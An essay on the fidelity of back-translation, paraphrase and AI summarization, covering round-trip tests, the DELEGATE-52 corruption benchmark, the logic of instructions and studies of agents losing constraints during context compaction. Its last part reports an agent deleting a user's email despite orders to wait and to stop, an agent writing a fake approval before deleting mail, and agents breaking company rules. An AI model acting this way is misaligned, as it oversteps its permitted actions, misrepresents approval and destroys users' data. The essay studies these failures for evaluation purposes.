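Psychologists who give one questionnaire to people in several countries need to know that differences in the answers come from the people and not from the wording. Often they can't read the translations. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), the psychologist Richard Brislin described a procedure that became standard. One bilingual person translates the questionnaire from English, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Raters compare the two English versions and mark differences in meaning, and the translators revise until the raters find none. Brislin studied the method with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who between them spoke ten languages besides English.

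Brislin knew that a back-translation could match the original English even when the translation was poor. Both translators may have learned to pair two words that don't quite match. A skilled back-translator can make sense of a bad translation and repair it without noticing. The first translator may also keep the grammar of the English, which makes the text easy to translate back but hard for anyone else to read. Brislin also wanted evidence that people respond to both versions of the questionnaire in the same way, which is close to Nida's equivalent effect.

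### Somers's case against the round trip

Once free translation websites appeared, people who knew no foreign languages began testing them by translating a text into another language and back, usually with the same system. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave three reasons not to trust the result.

A bad back-translation doesn't show which of the two translations went wrong. The website Babelfish turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, then turned the Italian into "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Someone who saw only the two English versions would have blamed the translation into Italian.

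A back-translation can match the original even when the translation is bad, because two errors can cancel out. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" literally into meaningless Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", and then translated that literally back into "tit for tat".

If one good human translator translated a text and another translated it back, they would not be expected to reproduce the original word for word. The content can change too, because equivalence can be what Pym calls directional, holding one way but not in reverse. For example, "englische Eliteschule" may be the right German for "Eton", but it will come back as "English elite school".

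Somers also tested whether round trips are a reliable guide to translation quality on average. He put four texts of about 100 sentences each through five translation websites and back. He scored each translation by the words it shared with a human translation, and each returned text by the words it shared with the original. On one measure, BLEU, the two sets of scores were unrelated (a correlation of −0.04). On another they correlated at 0.61, which he thought was far too weak to help anyone choose a website. In a second experiment, he put three difficult texts and three easy ones, including *Goldilocks* and some weather forecasts, through one of the websites. The translations of the easy texts had better BLEU scores, but after the round trip all six texts scored about the same.

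His explanation was that these systems translated word for word whenever they could not analyse a sentence. Translating back then produced much the same words as the original, but jumbled, and BLEU scores rise with matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. He admitted that human ratings might have given a different result. Researchers who repeated the comparison with neural translation systems, which don't copy words in this way, found that round trips did allow accurate evaluation. So his experiments are mainly evidence about the systems of 2005, but his three reasons don't depend on the technology.

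### Edits that a model can undo

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid the last of these problems by using only reversible tasks. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document and five to ten pairs of instructions. In one pair, the model must split a non-profit organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

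The model carries out each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the previous one, and then the next pair begins. The reconstruction score after k instructions is:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document and ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips. The function sim gives 1 if the two have the same content and 0 if none of the original content remains. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate sim function for each field. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, then weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably.

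They tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 instructions. These are some of the average scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models had lost about 25% on average by the end, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. A single round trip would not have shown how far apart GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 would end up. Scores were also much lower on longer documents. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and at 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

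Most of the damage was sudden, although the averages make it look gradual. Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its runs. A user of that model would therefore more often see a document remain nearly intact than lose a fifth of its content, and a few successful edits are poor evidence that the next one will be safe.

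Varying the instructions also made things worse. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated one pair of instructions ten times, but at 66.9 when the pairs alternated. Most environments had too few pairs for ten round trips without repeats, so Laban and colleagues suspect that a fully varied series of tasks would do more damage than their main results show.

### Deleted or altered?

To find out what kind of damage the models did, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after, in the 38 fields where a count made sense. If p is the share of the original number of elements still present, up to a maximum of 1, then:

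deletion = 1 − p

corruption = p − score

The two add up to the total loss. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the weakest models, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet it was 22% to 27%, so these models mostly kept the right number of entries and changed what was in them. Such changes are harder to notice than deletions because the document doesn't get shorter.

However, the method can't detect replacements. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same and the method classifies the whole loss as corruption. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures found a smaller difference between models, with deletions making up from 28% of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o.

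### Could a general similarity measure do the same job?

Writing 52 scoring programs is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether general-purpose measures would have given the same scores on 9,851 returned documents. GPT 5.4, used as an LLM judge, came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.634. The correlation fell to 0.474 on the harder half of the sample, where the returned document was about as long as the original.

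The paper concludes that general measures explain at most 25% of the variance in the specialized scores. That is true for the harder half of the sample, where the correlation of 0.474 gives 0.22 when squared, but the same calculation gives about 40% for the whole sample. Measures based on matching words often penalized harmless rewording too heavily. Embeddings and LLM judges tended to score too high, because a document with a few serious errors still closely resembles the original.

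The specialized scores are not a perfect standard either. They rely on debatable choices, such as counting a recipe's tips half as much as its ingredients, and a cook might disagree. But these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to check a long document by asking a model whether two versions match. That task is easier than judging a summary, because the two texts are supposed to be the same.

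### What the reconstruction score can miss

Like any round-trip test, DELEGATE-52 can't show whether an error came from the first edit or the one meant to reverse it. It also gives a perfect score to a model that ignores both instructions and returns the document unchanged. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 steps, and it judged that the models had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% they had attempted only part, which probably makes the edit easier to reverse and the scores a little too high.

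Errors that cancel out are a more serious worry. The researchers argue that this is improbable, because a language model is partly random and would have to make exactly the opposite mistake on the way back. They add that when they inspected the documents, low scores reflected real damage. But a cancelled error produces a high score, so inspecting low ones wouldn't reveal it. Cancelling also doesn't have to be a coincidence. A model that drops the salt from a bread recipe may well put it back because bread recipes contain salt.

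Many ordinary requests also have no inverse. "Make this recipe more appealing" has many acceptable results, and no instruction could turn them all back into the same original. Laban and colleagues made some otherwise irreversible edits reversible by having the model keep a record. For example, the model saves the original order of a document's sections in a separate file before rearranging them. This works when the lost information is small enough to write down.

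Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. It adds that commercial products often include checks between steps, which should catch some of the errors. The paper did test four models with basic tools for reading files and running code, and all four did slightly worse with them. The post reports one clear exception to the general pattern, Python code, which lost less than 1% on average.

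The newest models in the test date from early 2026. Later ones, such as GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5, may do much better, since the GPT models' scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 within 16 months, from GPT 4o to GPT 5.4.

### Did the harmful prompts stay harmful?

If only one property of a text matters, an auditor can check it directly in the translation, without translating back. For example, safety researchers use collections of harmful and harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses the right ones. Most of these collections are in English. If a translator softens a harmful request, the test is no longer valid, because a model can answer the softened version without doing anything wrong.

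Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate several such collections into 11 languages. A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, then labelled 1,213 of the English prompts and all their translations as harmful or benign, seeing one version at a time. The translation received the same label as its English source in 92.6% of cases. Of the prompts labelled harmful in English, 6.7% were labelled benign in translation.

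The judge makes mistakes of its own, so translation did not necessarily change 7.4% of the prompts. The judge agreed with the collections' original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts and on 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language. Al Sahili and colleagues treat that drop of at most 3.5 percentage points as a rough indication of how many labels translation changed. Nobody who knew both languages had checked the results by hand. Agreement was higher for blatantly harmful requests (99.2%) than for a collection that pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones (89.7%), where a small change of wording can matter most.

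When the same judge compared each translation with its source, it rated 99.4% to 99.9% of the prompts in each of these collections as keeping their intent. Some of the difference must come from errors in the separate labels. But a judge that can see the harmful original may also read its intent into a softened translation, much as Brislin's back-translator could repair a bad translation.

Al Sahili and colleagues also ran a round trip, using an independent model to translate the prompts back so that no system could reverse its own mistakes. The embeddings of the returned prompts were very similar to those of the originals, with each collection averaging between 0.92 and 0.95. A softened request on the same topic could easily score that high. Another check found that 274 items across the whole project, or 1.2%, were still in English. Nearly all of these would have passed a round trip, since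 untranslated text comes back almost unchanged.

### Why a summary has no way back

A summary can't be turned back into its source, because many different sources share the same summary. Rendering B of the refund policy, "Staff may refund up to $200 without approval", is a faithful summary of the shop's rules. It would be equally faithful to rules that allowed refunds to any card, or that ended in June, so a reader can't tell from B which policy it came from. Keeping a record of what was left out, as in DELEGATE-52, wouldn't help, because a complete record would amount to most of the policy.

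A model that is asked to expand B into a full policy will still write one. It might produce this:

> Staff may refund up to $200 without approval. Larger refunds need a manager's approval. Never refund to a different card. Staff must keep a copy of every receipt.

The first rule comes from B and the other three are guesses. The guess about cards is right, because many shops have that rule. The one about larger refunds is close, but it turns "probably" into a firm requirement, and the one about receipts has taken the place of the end date. If each rule counts for a quarter of the score, the formulas for deletion and corruption give:

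| Text compared with the policy | Rules present | Score | Deletion | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B after expansion | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

B left out three rules, but after the expansion the calculation shows no deletions. Two of the omissions look like alterations, and the third, the ban on using a different card, goes undetected because that rule is common enough to guess. The comparison does catch the missing end date, which nobody could have guessed.

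The clerk sees only B, which doesn't mention cards, and not the expanded version. An agent is in the same position after context compaction, when it has only the shortened history. A stronger model would probably guess more of the missing rules when expanding B, so the round-trip score could rise even if the clerk's summary stays the same.

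## When do two instructions ask for the same thing?

The refund policy is partly what Reiss called an operative text, one meant to get its readers to act. A clerk or an agent who has only a shortened version will act on that version. Most tests of fidelity were built for statements and check whether one entails another, but an instruction such as "Never refund to a different card" is neither true nor false.

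People reason from one instruction to another. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, imagines a restaurant sign telling people not to enter without a reservation and proper dress. Someone who tells a well-dressed stranger to stay out if she has no reservation can fairly say that this follows from the sign. Yet logic seems to deal only with things that can be true or false, while instructions seem to have a logic too. Philosophers call this puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma.

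The usual solution is to replace truth with satisfaction. You satisfy "If it rains, run" if it rains and you run, and violate it if it rains and you don't. If it stays dry, you do neither, which Vranas calls avoiding the instruction.

### Compliance conditions

Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, begin with the idea that an instruction's meaning lies in its compliance conditions, which define what someone's conduct must be like to comply with it. If φ is an instruction and c is a possible course of conduct, the compliance set of φ is:

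|φ| = {c : c complies with φ}

One instruction then entails another if everyone who complies with the first automatically complies with the second, or |φ| ⊆ |ψ|.

This separates harmless omissions from harmful ones. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, Vranas (2011) describes an exam that tells candidates to answer exactly three of six questions, not to answer both question 3 and question 5, and to answer at least one even-numbered question. There are 20 ways to choose three questions. The second instruction leaves 16, all of which include an even number. An editor could therefore delete the third instruction without changing what candidates may do, although a coverage score would count it as lost.

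### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a problem with this kind of entailment. Anyone who complies with "Post the letter" also complies with "Post the letter or burn it", so the first should entail the second. But someone told to post a letter has no permission to burn it.

This kind of weakening is safe for statements. If Maria emailed the file to Dana in payroll, then she emailed it to payroll. But if the instruction "email the file to Dana in payroll" becomes "email the file to payroll", an agent may send it to the whole department. A check for entailment would still pass this change, which is common in summaries.

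The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* reports that some philosophers answer Ross by defending the inference and attributing the puzzle to confusion or to how people talk. Nobody who knew that John had to mail a letter would say only that he had to mail it or burn it. This may justify the inference, but it doesn't help us judge renderings, because a rendering often does give its reader only the weaker instruction. Other philosophers reject the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory.

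Aloni and Ciardelli's own reply is that "or" grants options. On their account, an instruction describes a set of permitted courses of conduct, which has to meet two conditions:

1. Every course of conduct in the set complies with the instruction.
2. For each alternative that the instruction offers, the set includes a course of conduct that takes that alternative and none of the others.

"Post the letter or burn it" therefore allows burning the letter without posting it, and "Post the letter" rules that out, so the two instructions are incompatible. For the same reason, two doctors disagree if one tells a patient to drink milk or apple juice and the other forbids milk. The patient could comply with both by drinking juice, but the second doctor has ruled out an option that the first one gave.

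Vranas thinks that people have conflicting intuitions about Ross's example and that nobody can resolve the conflict, because there are two kinds of validity. For instructions without an "if", an inference is weakly valid when whoever satisfies the first instruction also satisfies the second, and strongly valid only when the two are the same instruction. Weak validity is too lenient for judging a paraphrase.

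An entailment test can be too lenient even when the inference seems good. In Vranas's university admissions example, "If your score is at least 600, apply" seems to entail "If your score is at least 700, apply". By the same reasoning, "Get a sign-off for refunds over $200" entails "Get a sign-off for refunds over $500". But a clerk who has read only the second version will pay out a $350 refund without the sign-off that the first version requires.

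In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin offers counterexamples to the way a more recent solution, by the philosopher Kit Fine, treats commands joined by "and". An auditor can leave this formal debate unsettled and still use Aloni and Ciardelli's insight that two instructions ask for the same thing if they rule out the same actions and leave the same options open.

### Eight kinds of refund

The refund policy is small enough to check this completely, at least for the three features it mentions most directly: whether the refund is over $200, whether it goes to the same card, and whether a manager has signed off. These give eight cases, all before 31 March. The table treats each rendering as the whole policy.

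| Refund | Source | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200, same card, signed off | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Up to $200, same card, not signed off | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Up to $200, different card, signed off | forbidden | forbidden | **allowed** | forbidden |
| Up to $200, different card, not signed off | forbidden | forbidden | **allowed** | forbidden |
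| Over $200, same card, signed off | allowed | allowed | **no rule** | allowed |
| Over $200, same card, not signed off | probably forbidden | **forbidden** | **no rule** | probably forbidden |
| Over $200, different card, signed off | forbidden | forbidden | **no rule** | forbidden |
| Over $200, different card, not signed off | forbidden | forbidden | **no rule** | forbidden |

Rendering A differs from the source in one case. Rendering B differs in six, because it wrongly permits two kinds of refund and has no rule for four others. Rendering C matches the source in every case, since its invented reason doesn't change what anyone may do in them.

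B consists of a single permission, which nobody can violate, so looking only at compliance conditions would not reveal anything wrong with it. The four blanks are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative gaps, cases that an authority has neither required, permitted nor forbidden. Standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) doesn't allow for gaps, but real rules have many of them.

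The effect of a gap depends on the reader. A clerk who thinks that anything not forbidden is allowed will pay all eight kinds of refund, including four that the source prohibits. A clerk who thinks she needs explicit permission will still pay the two wrongly permitted kinds, and will also turn away a customer whose $350 refund a manager has already approved. Vranas gives a reason to expect the first reading. A student whose adviser says only "If you study engineering, do not study philosophy" can usually assume that she is free to choose whether to study engineering.

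### Equal legal effect

Legal translators have worked with a standard of this kind for decades. Susan Šarčević wrote in 1997 that lawyers can't expect versions of a law in two languages to be equal in meaning, but do expect them to be "equal in legal effect", so that the same case is decided the same way under either (quoted in Leung 2004, *Assessing Parallel Texts in Legal Translation*). She later asked for equal meaning as well, and for the translator to preserve the law's original intent (reported in Gotti 2016, *The Translation of Legal Texts*).

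The European Union has 24 official languages, and every version of its legislation has equal authority. Sosoni and Biel (2018), in *EU Legal Culture and Translation*, point out that people draft it mainly in English. Officially, though, no version is the source, and courts have to decide what happens when versions diverge.

In 1969 the European Court of Justice ruled on a scheme that let people on welfare benefits buy cheap butter if they showed a coupon. The German version required the coupon to carry the holder's name, and Erich Stauder objected to telling shopkeepers who he was. Other language versions required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. The Court refused to read any one version in isolation and chose the less demanding reading, because that was enough to achieve the scheme's aim.

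So the versions had equal legal effect partly because a judge later gave it to them. Leung asks whether this makes the judge the ultimate assessor of a legal translation, since judges have interpretation rules for reconciling texts that differ. An agent working from rendering B has no such help, because it can't compare B with another version and nothing in B suggests that one exists.

### Changing the wording of court rules but not the rules

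The restyling of the US federal court rules is a closer parallel to AI paraphrase, because it took place within one language. Over several decades, committees rewrote successive sets of procedural rules in plainer English. The appellate rules took effect in 1998 and the civil rules in 2007. The drafting consultant Joseph Kimble describes the ground rules in *Redrafting the Federal Court Rules* (Kimble, 2025). The style consultants had the final say on purely stylistic changes, even when committee members disliked the result. If even a small minority thought a change was substantive, that minority usually prevailed. Most decisions were easy, but each set of rules produced dozens of arguable ones, and the archives hold more than 750 documents discussing points in the civil rules alone.

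Some proposed amendments seemed to change the meaning. Rosenthal's *Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee* (2004) put these on a separate "Style-Substance" track, even though they were modest and looked uncontroversial. An official *Supersession Memorandum* asserted that each of the other rules would keep "the same substantive meaning" on the day the new wording took effect.

Rule 1 shows how hard it is to judge from the words whether two instructions ask for the same thing. In the side-by-side text from U.S. Courts, the old version provides that the rules "shall be construed" to secure a just, speedy and inexpensive outcome, and the new version changes "shall" to "should". In ordinary English, this looks like a change from a command to advice. The committee replaced "shall" because it can mean "must", "may" or something else, and chose a clearer word for each rule based on the context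 and how courts had already interpreted the rule. The changes are "intended to be stylistic only", according to a note under Rule 1.

Some commentators still had doubts. Parker (2007), in *Newspeak in Court Rules*, attacked the project's slogan, "clarity without change", and called for further review. Dorf (2007), in *Meet the New Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, was grateful for rules that his students could read without buying a plain-English guide. But according to the legal blog post *FRCP Amendments Not So “Stylistic” After All?*, he also warned that the new wording might introduce unintended ambiguities and thereby change the rules' substance.

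Under the committee's note, judges are to read the new words as they read the old ones, and they have almost seventy years of decisions to consult. A model that receives a paraphrased instruction normally gets only the new words, so the minority rule would suit AI editing better. It will produce false alarms, but each one only leaves a clumsy sentence unchanged.

### Equivalent effect as a behavioural test

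Nida's critics asked how anyone could measure equivalent effect. An auditor can measure it when the reader is an AI agent. She writes each of the eight cases as a customer's request and gives the agent the source as its instructions. She runs each case 100 times, starting afresh each time, and counts how often the agent takes each action. Then she repeats the test with the rendering as the instructions. A human clerk could take such a test only once or twice, because she would remember the earlier versions. Researchers who study context compaction run similar tests to see whether agents still follow an instruction.

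A simple measure of the difference in one case is:

d = ½ × Σ |p(action | source) − p(action | rendering)|

The sum covers every action the agent might take. The result is 0 if the agent behaves identically under both texts and 1 if its actions never overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer wants $350 back on the same card and no manager has signed:

| | Pays | Fetches a manager | Refuses |
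|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Rendering A | 0 | 85 | 15 |

Here d is ½ × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05), or 0.30. Two batches of 100 runs with the source alone would typically differ by about 0.07 through chance, so the change from "probably need" to "must have" has a clear effect. A and C had the same faithfulness score.

The test can also detect differences that the table misses, such as whether a particular agent counts itself among the "staff" in C's version of the card ban. Nobody can tell that from the sentence alone, but a few hundred runs would probably show it.

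### What the results depend on

They depend first on the reader. A cautious agent might fetch a manager for every refund over $200, whichever text it has, and then A would pass. Models also differ from people, for instance in how broadly they read research conclusions. If the rendering is meant for one agent, the auditor can manage this by testing that agent and repeating the test whenever its developer updates it. If the rendering is for shop staff, the auditor can only guess at their behaviour from a model's.

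The choice of cases matters just as much. By April the source's rules have ended, but rendering B still permits four of the eight kinds of refund, and none of the cases in the table would show this. Adding the date as a fourth feature makes 16 cases, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number. A fifth feature might be whether a clerk may split a $350 refund into two of $175.

An auditor who draws up cases from the source alone will also miss what a rendering adds. To test whether "to prevent fraud" matters, the auditor needs a case where a customer who obviously isn't a fraud, such as one the staff have known for years, asks for $350 without a sign-off. The auditor would think of that case only after reading rendering C, so the cases should come from both texts.

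A harder problem is that the reader might have done the same thing without the instruction. Vranas says that if I order you to get out and you leave because you were already going to, you have satisfied my order but arguably not obeyed it. Many agents will have learned in training that shops don't refund to a different card. Suppose an agent refuses such refunds 95 times in 100 with no policy, 100 times with the source, and 95 times with B. Then d is only 0.05, which could be chance, and B appears to have preserved a ban that it left out. Round trips fail in the same way when a model guesses the missing rule.

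Running the cases without a policy at least identifies those in which the source makes little difference. The auditor can then make those cases harder, perhaps with a customer whose old card is closed and whose rent is due.

Vranas suggests that "Get out" can express two different orders, one you satisfy by leaving for any reason and one you satisfy only by leaving because of the order. A shop that cares only where the money goes may be content with the first kind, and may feel it has lost nothing if the agent refuses without being told to. But I expect most shops to want the ban in writing, because an agent's habits can change under pressure or with the next model.

 

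Finally, a good rewrite may be meant to change what readers do. The restyled court rules were meant to be easier to follow, so lawyers who had misread the old wording should have started to behave differently. A test that rewards identical behaviour would count that change as a failure. To avoid this, someone who knows the policy can write down the right answer for each case before any runs, as in the table of eight refunds, and then check both texts against those answers. This works for seven of the eight refunds, but the shop never decided whether a $350 refund to the same card needs a sign-off, so in that case the auditor can only compare how the agent behaves under each text.

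## Do instructions survive when AI agents summarize their own history?

An agent that receives only rendering B of the refund policy can't know about the ban on using a different card. In February 2026, an agent received its instructions in full but later lost one of them. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", she wrote, and during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

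The agent began clearing out her mail. Her screenshots show her writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes, while it kept running commands to delete everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Her post drew close to 10 million views, Fortune (2026) reports. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she called the incident a "rookie mistake" and had grown overconfident because the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox.

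Yue herself blamed compaction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* presents that explanation as her report. Gizmodo complicates it by reporting that the agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had "violated" it. But Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes Yue asking the agent what had happened, given that she had told it to wait for approval. The agent could have picked up the rule from her question, so its answer is weak evidence about what was in its context while it was deleting.

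### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular agents run, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code:

1. The software starts a history with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of each tool the model may use.
2. It adds the user's message.
3. It sends the history to the model, which replies with text and perhaps a request to use a tool, such as one that lists emails.
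4. It runs the tool, adds the result to the history and goes back to step 3, until the model stops asking for tools.
5. Whenever the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, often at 90% to 95%, the software has a model summarize it. The summary replaces the history, and the loop continues.

The model has no other record of the session, because it receives only what the software sends with each call. An instruction that the user typed once, an hour ago, is usually stored only in the history. The system prompt is safer, since the software normally sends it again with every call. The next compaction works on a text that already contains the previous summary.

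The software usually keeps the full transcript on disk, but summarizing it again for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to summarize a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. To save effort, some agents select parts of the history instead of summarizing it, for instance by keeping only the latest messages or deleting old tool results.

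### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation with an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. They instructed the agent, which used the open model gpt-oss-120b, to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. A script repeatedly prompted it to continue but never approved a deletion. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using OpenClaw's summary instructions.

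The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and lost it in 75. After compaction, the agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule survived (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%).

Wang and colleagues ran 100 continuations, but these came from only 20 histories with one summary each, continued five times with differently worded prompts. Only five of the summaries kept the rule. Still, the other 15 left it out even though the instructions for writing the summary included a heading for "Constraints & Preferences".

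When the script restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted at the same time. A possible reason is that some summaries had also changed the task, and adding the missing rule doesn't correct that. In the session Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

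### Counting what the summary keeps

In the main study, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as giving measurements in metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder, and inserted them one at a time into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still stated the constraint. It agreed with a human reader on all 50 summaries that both checked.

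On average, the constraint survived in 17% of cases. That figure includes two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes less informative words, and both kept almost none of the constraints. Without them, the average is about 23%, but the results vary widely. GPT-5.4-mini, with OpenClaw's summary instructions, kept 98% of the constraints in research histories but only 6.7% in chats.

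A summary can state a rule that the agent then ignores, and an agent can follow a rule by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave the model a request with two possible responses, one of which breaks the constraint, and counted how often it picked the other. Effective retention compares three of these compliance rates:

effective retention = (c − n) ÷ (u − n)

Here c is the rate after compaction, n is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and u is the rate when the constraint is added again after the summary. Subtracting n removes the cases in which the model would have complied anyway, which is the correction that a test of the refund agent also needs. For gpt-oss-120b with tool-use histories and Anthropic's standard summary instructions, the rates were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

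(58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 ÷ 52.2 = 0.238

So the summary preserved about 24% of the effect that the constraint could have had. Compaction caused only part of the loss. With the full history, including the constraint, the model complied 65.1% of the time, which is only 36% of the possible effect by the same formula. A model can easily overlook one sentence at the start of 100,000 tokens, even when that sentence is still there.

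The multiple-choice format may understate the harm from compaction. In a smaller test with six of the constraints, the model could write its own reply or call a tool. It complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, only slightly above the 27.8% with no constraint.

Four things affected whether a constraint survived:

- *Length.* With histories of 10,000 tokens from tool use, the best compactors kept around 90%, and the share fell as histories grew. The summaries hardly grew at all. One compactor averaged 533 tokens for the shortest histories and 631 for histories ten times as long.
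- *Position.* The same compactor kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message.
- *Wording.* Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's instructions. Repeating a constraint helped too, but the gain levelled off after about 30 repetitions.
- *Type.* Summaries were worst at keeping constraints on how to work, such as always searching the web before answering.

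The chat histories are the most artificial. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer might reasonably treat a remark in the first as out of date. But the research histories were continuous, and gpt-oss-120b still kept at most 19.6% there. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that programmers had written in real requests for code changes, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

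### High scores with missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that losing this much often doesn't make agents do worse at their tasks. They had agents replicate machine learning papers, rebuild software from scratch and train small language models, and forced compaction at points from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in about a million tokens. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 on the paper replications with the earliest compaction, compared with about 0.60 when compaction came later.

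In the software task, the agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The request includes three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and make the implementation original. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, although the summary instructions asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed considerably:

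| Model | Average rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues attribute the growing loss to each summary building on the one before, so nothing restores a rule once it is lost. That must be part of the explanation, but the mix of models matters too. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the averages for later compactions come mostly from the models that lost more to begin with.

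The agent can keep working after losing so much because its work is on disk. After compaction it can open its own files and see what it has built. But no file records that it mustn't use the internet. DELEGATE-52 gives a fresh instruction at every step, so it can't reveal this kind of loss either.

Salle and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens when people steer an agent as it works. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in the controlled experiments. It lost 6.2% of the feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent may change. A second judge model counted more losses overall (24.5% instead of 19%), but again found the fewest among feature requirements.

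A summary can therefore serve the task well and still omit the limits on it. The summarizer needs the goal, the progress so far and the next step to continue at all, but it needs a prohibition only to continue *correctly*. Such a summarizer might turn the refund policy into Rendering B. An evaluator who counted the small refunds the clerk processed would find nothing wrong.

### Do agents break the rules they lose?

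A missing rule does harm only when it applies, so each scenario in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) creates a situation where it does. The scenario starts with a company rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and then a user asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so this part needs no LLM judge.

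None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in their context. They broke it in 30% of episodes after compaction, and in 47% when they had never been given it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Violations rose most for arbitrary company rules, by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The models' training made up for some of what the summary had lost, as it does when an agent refuses refunds to a different card out of habit.

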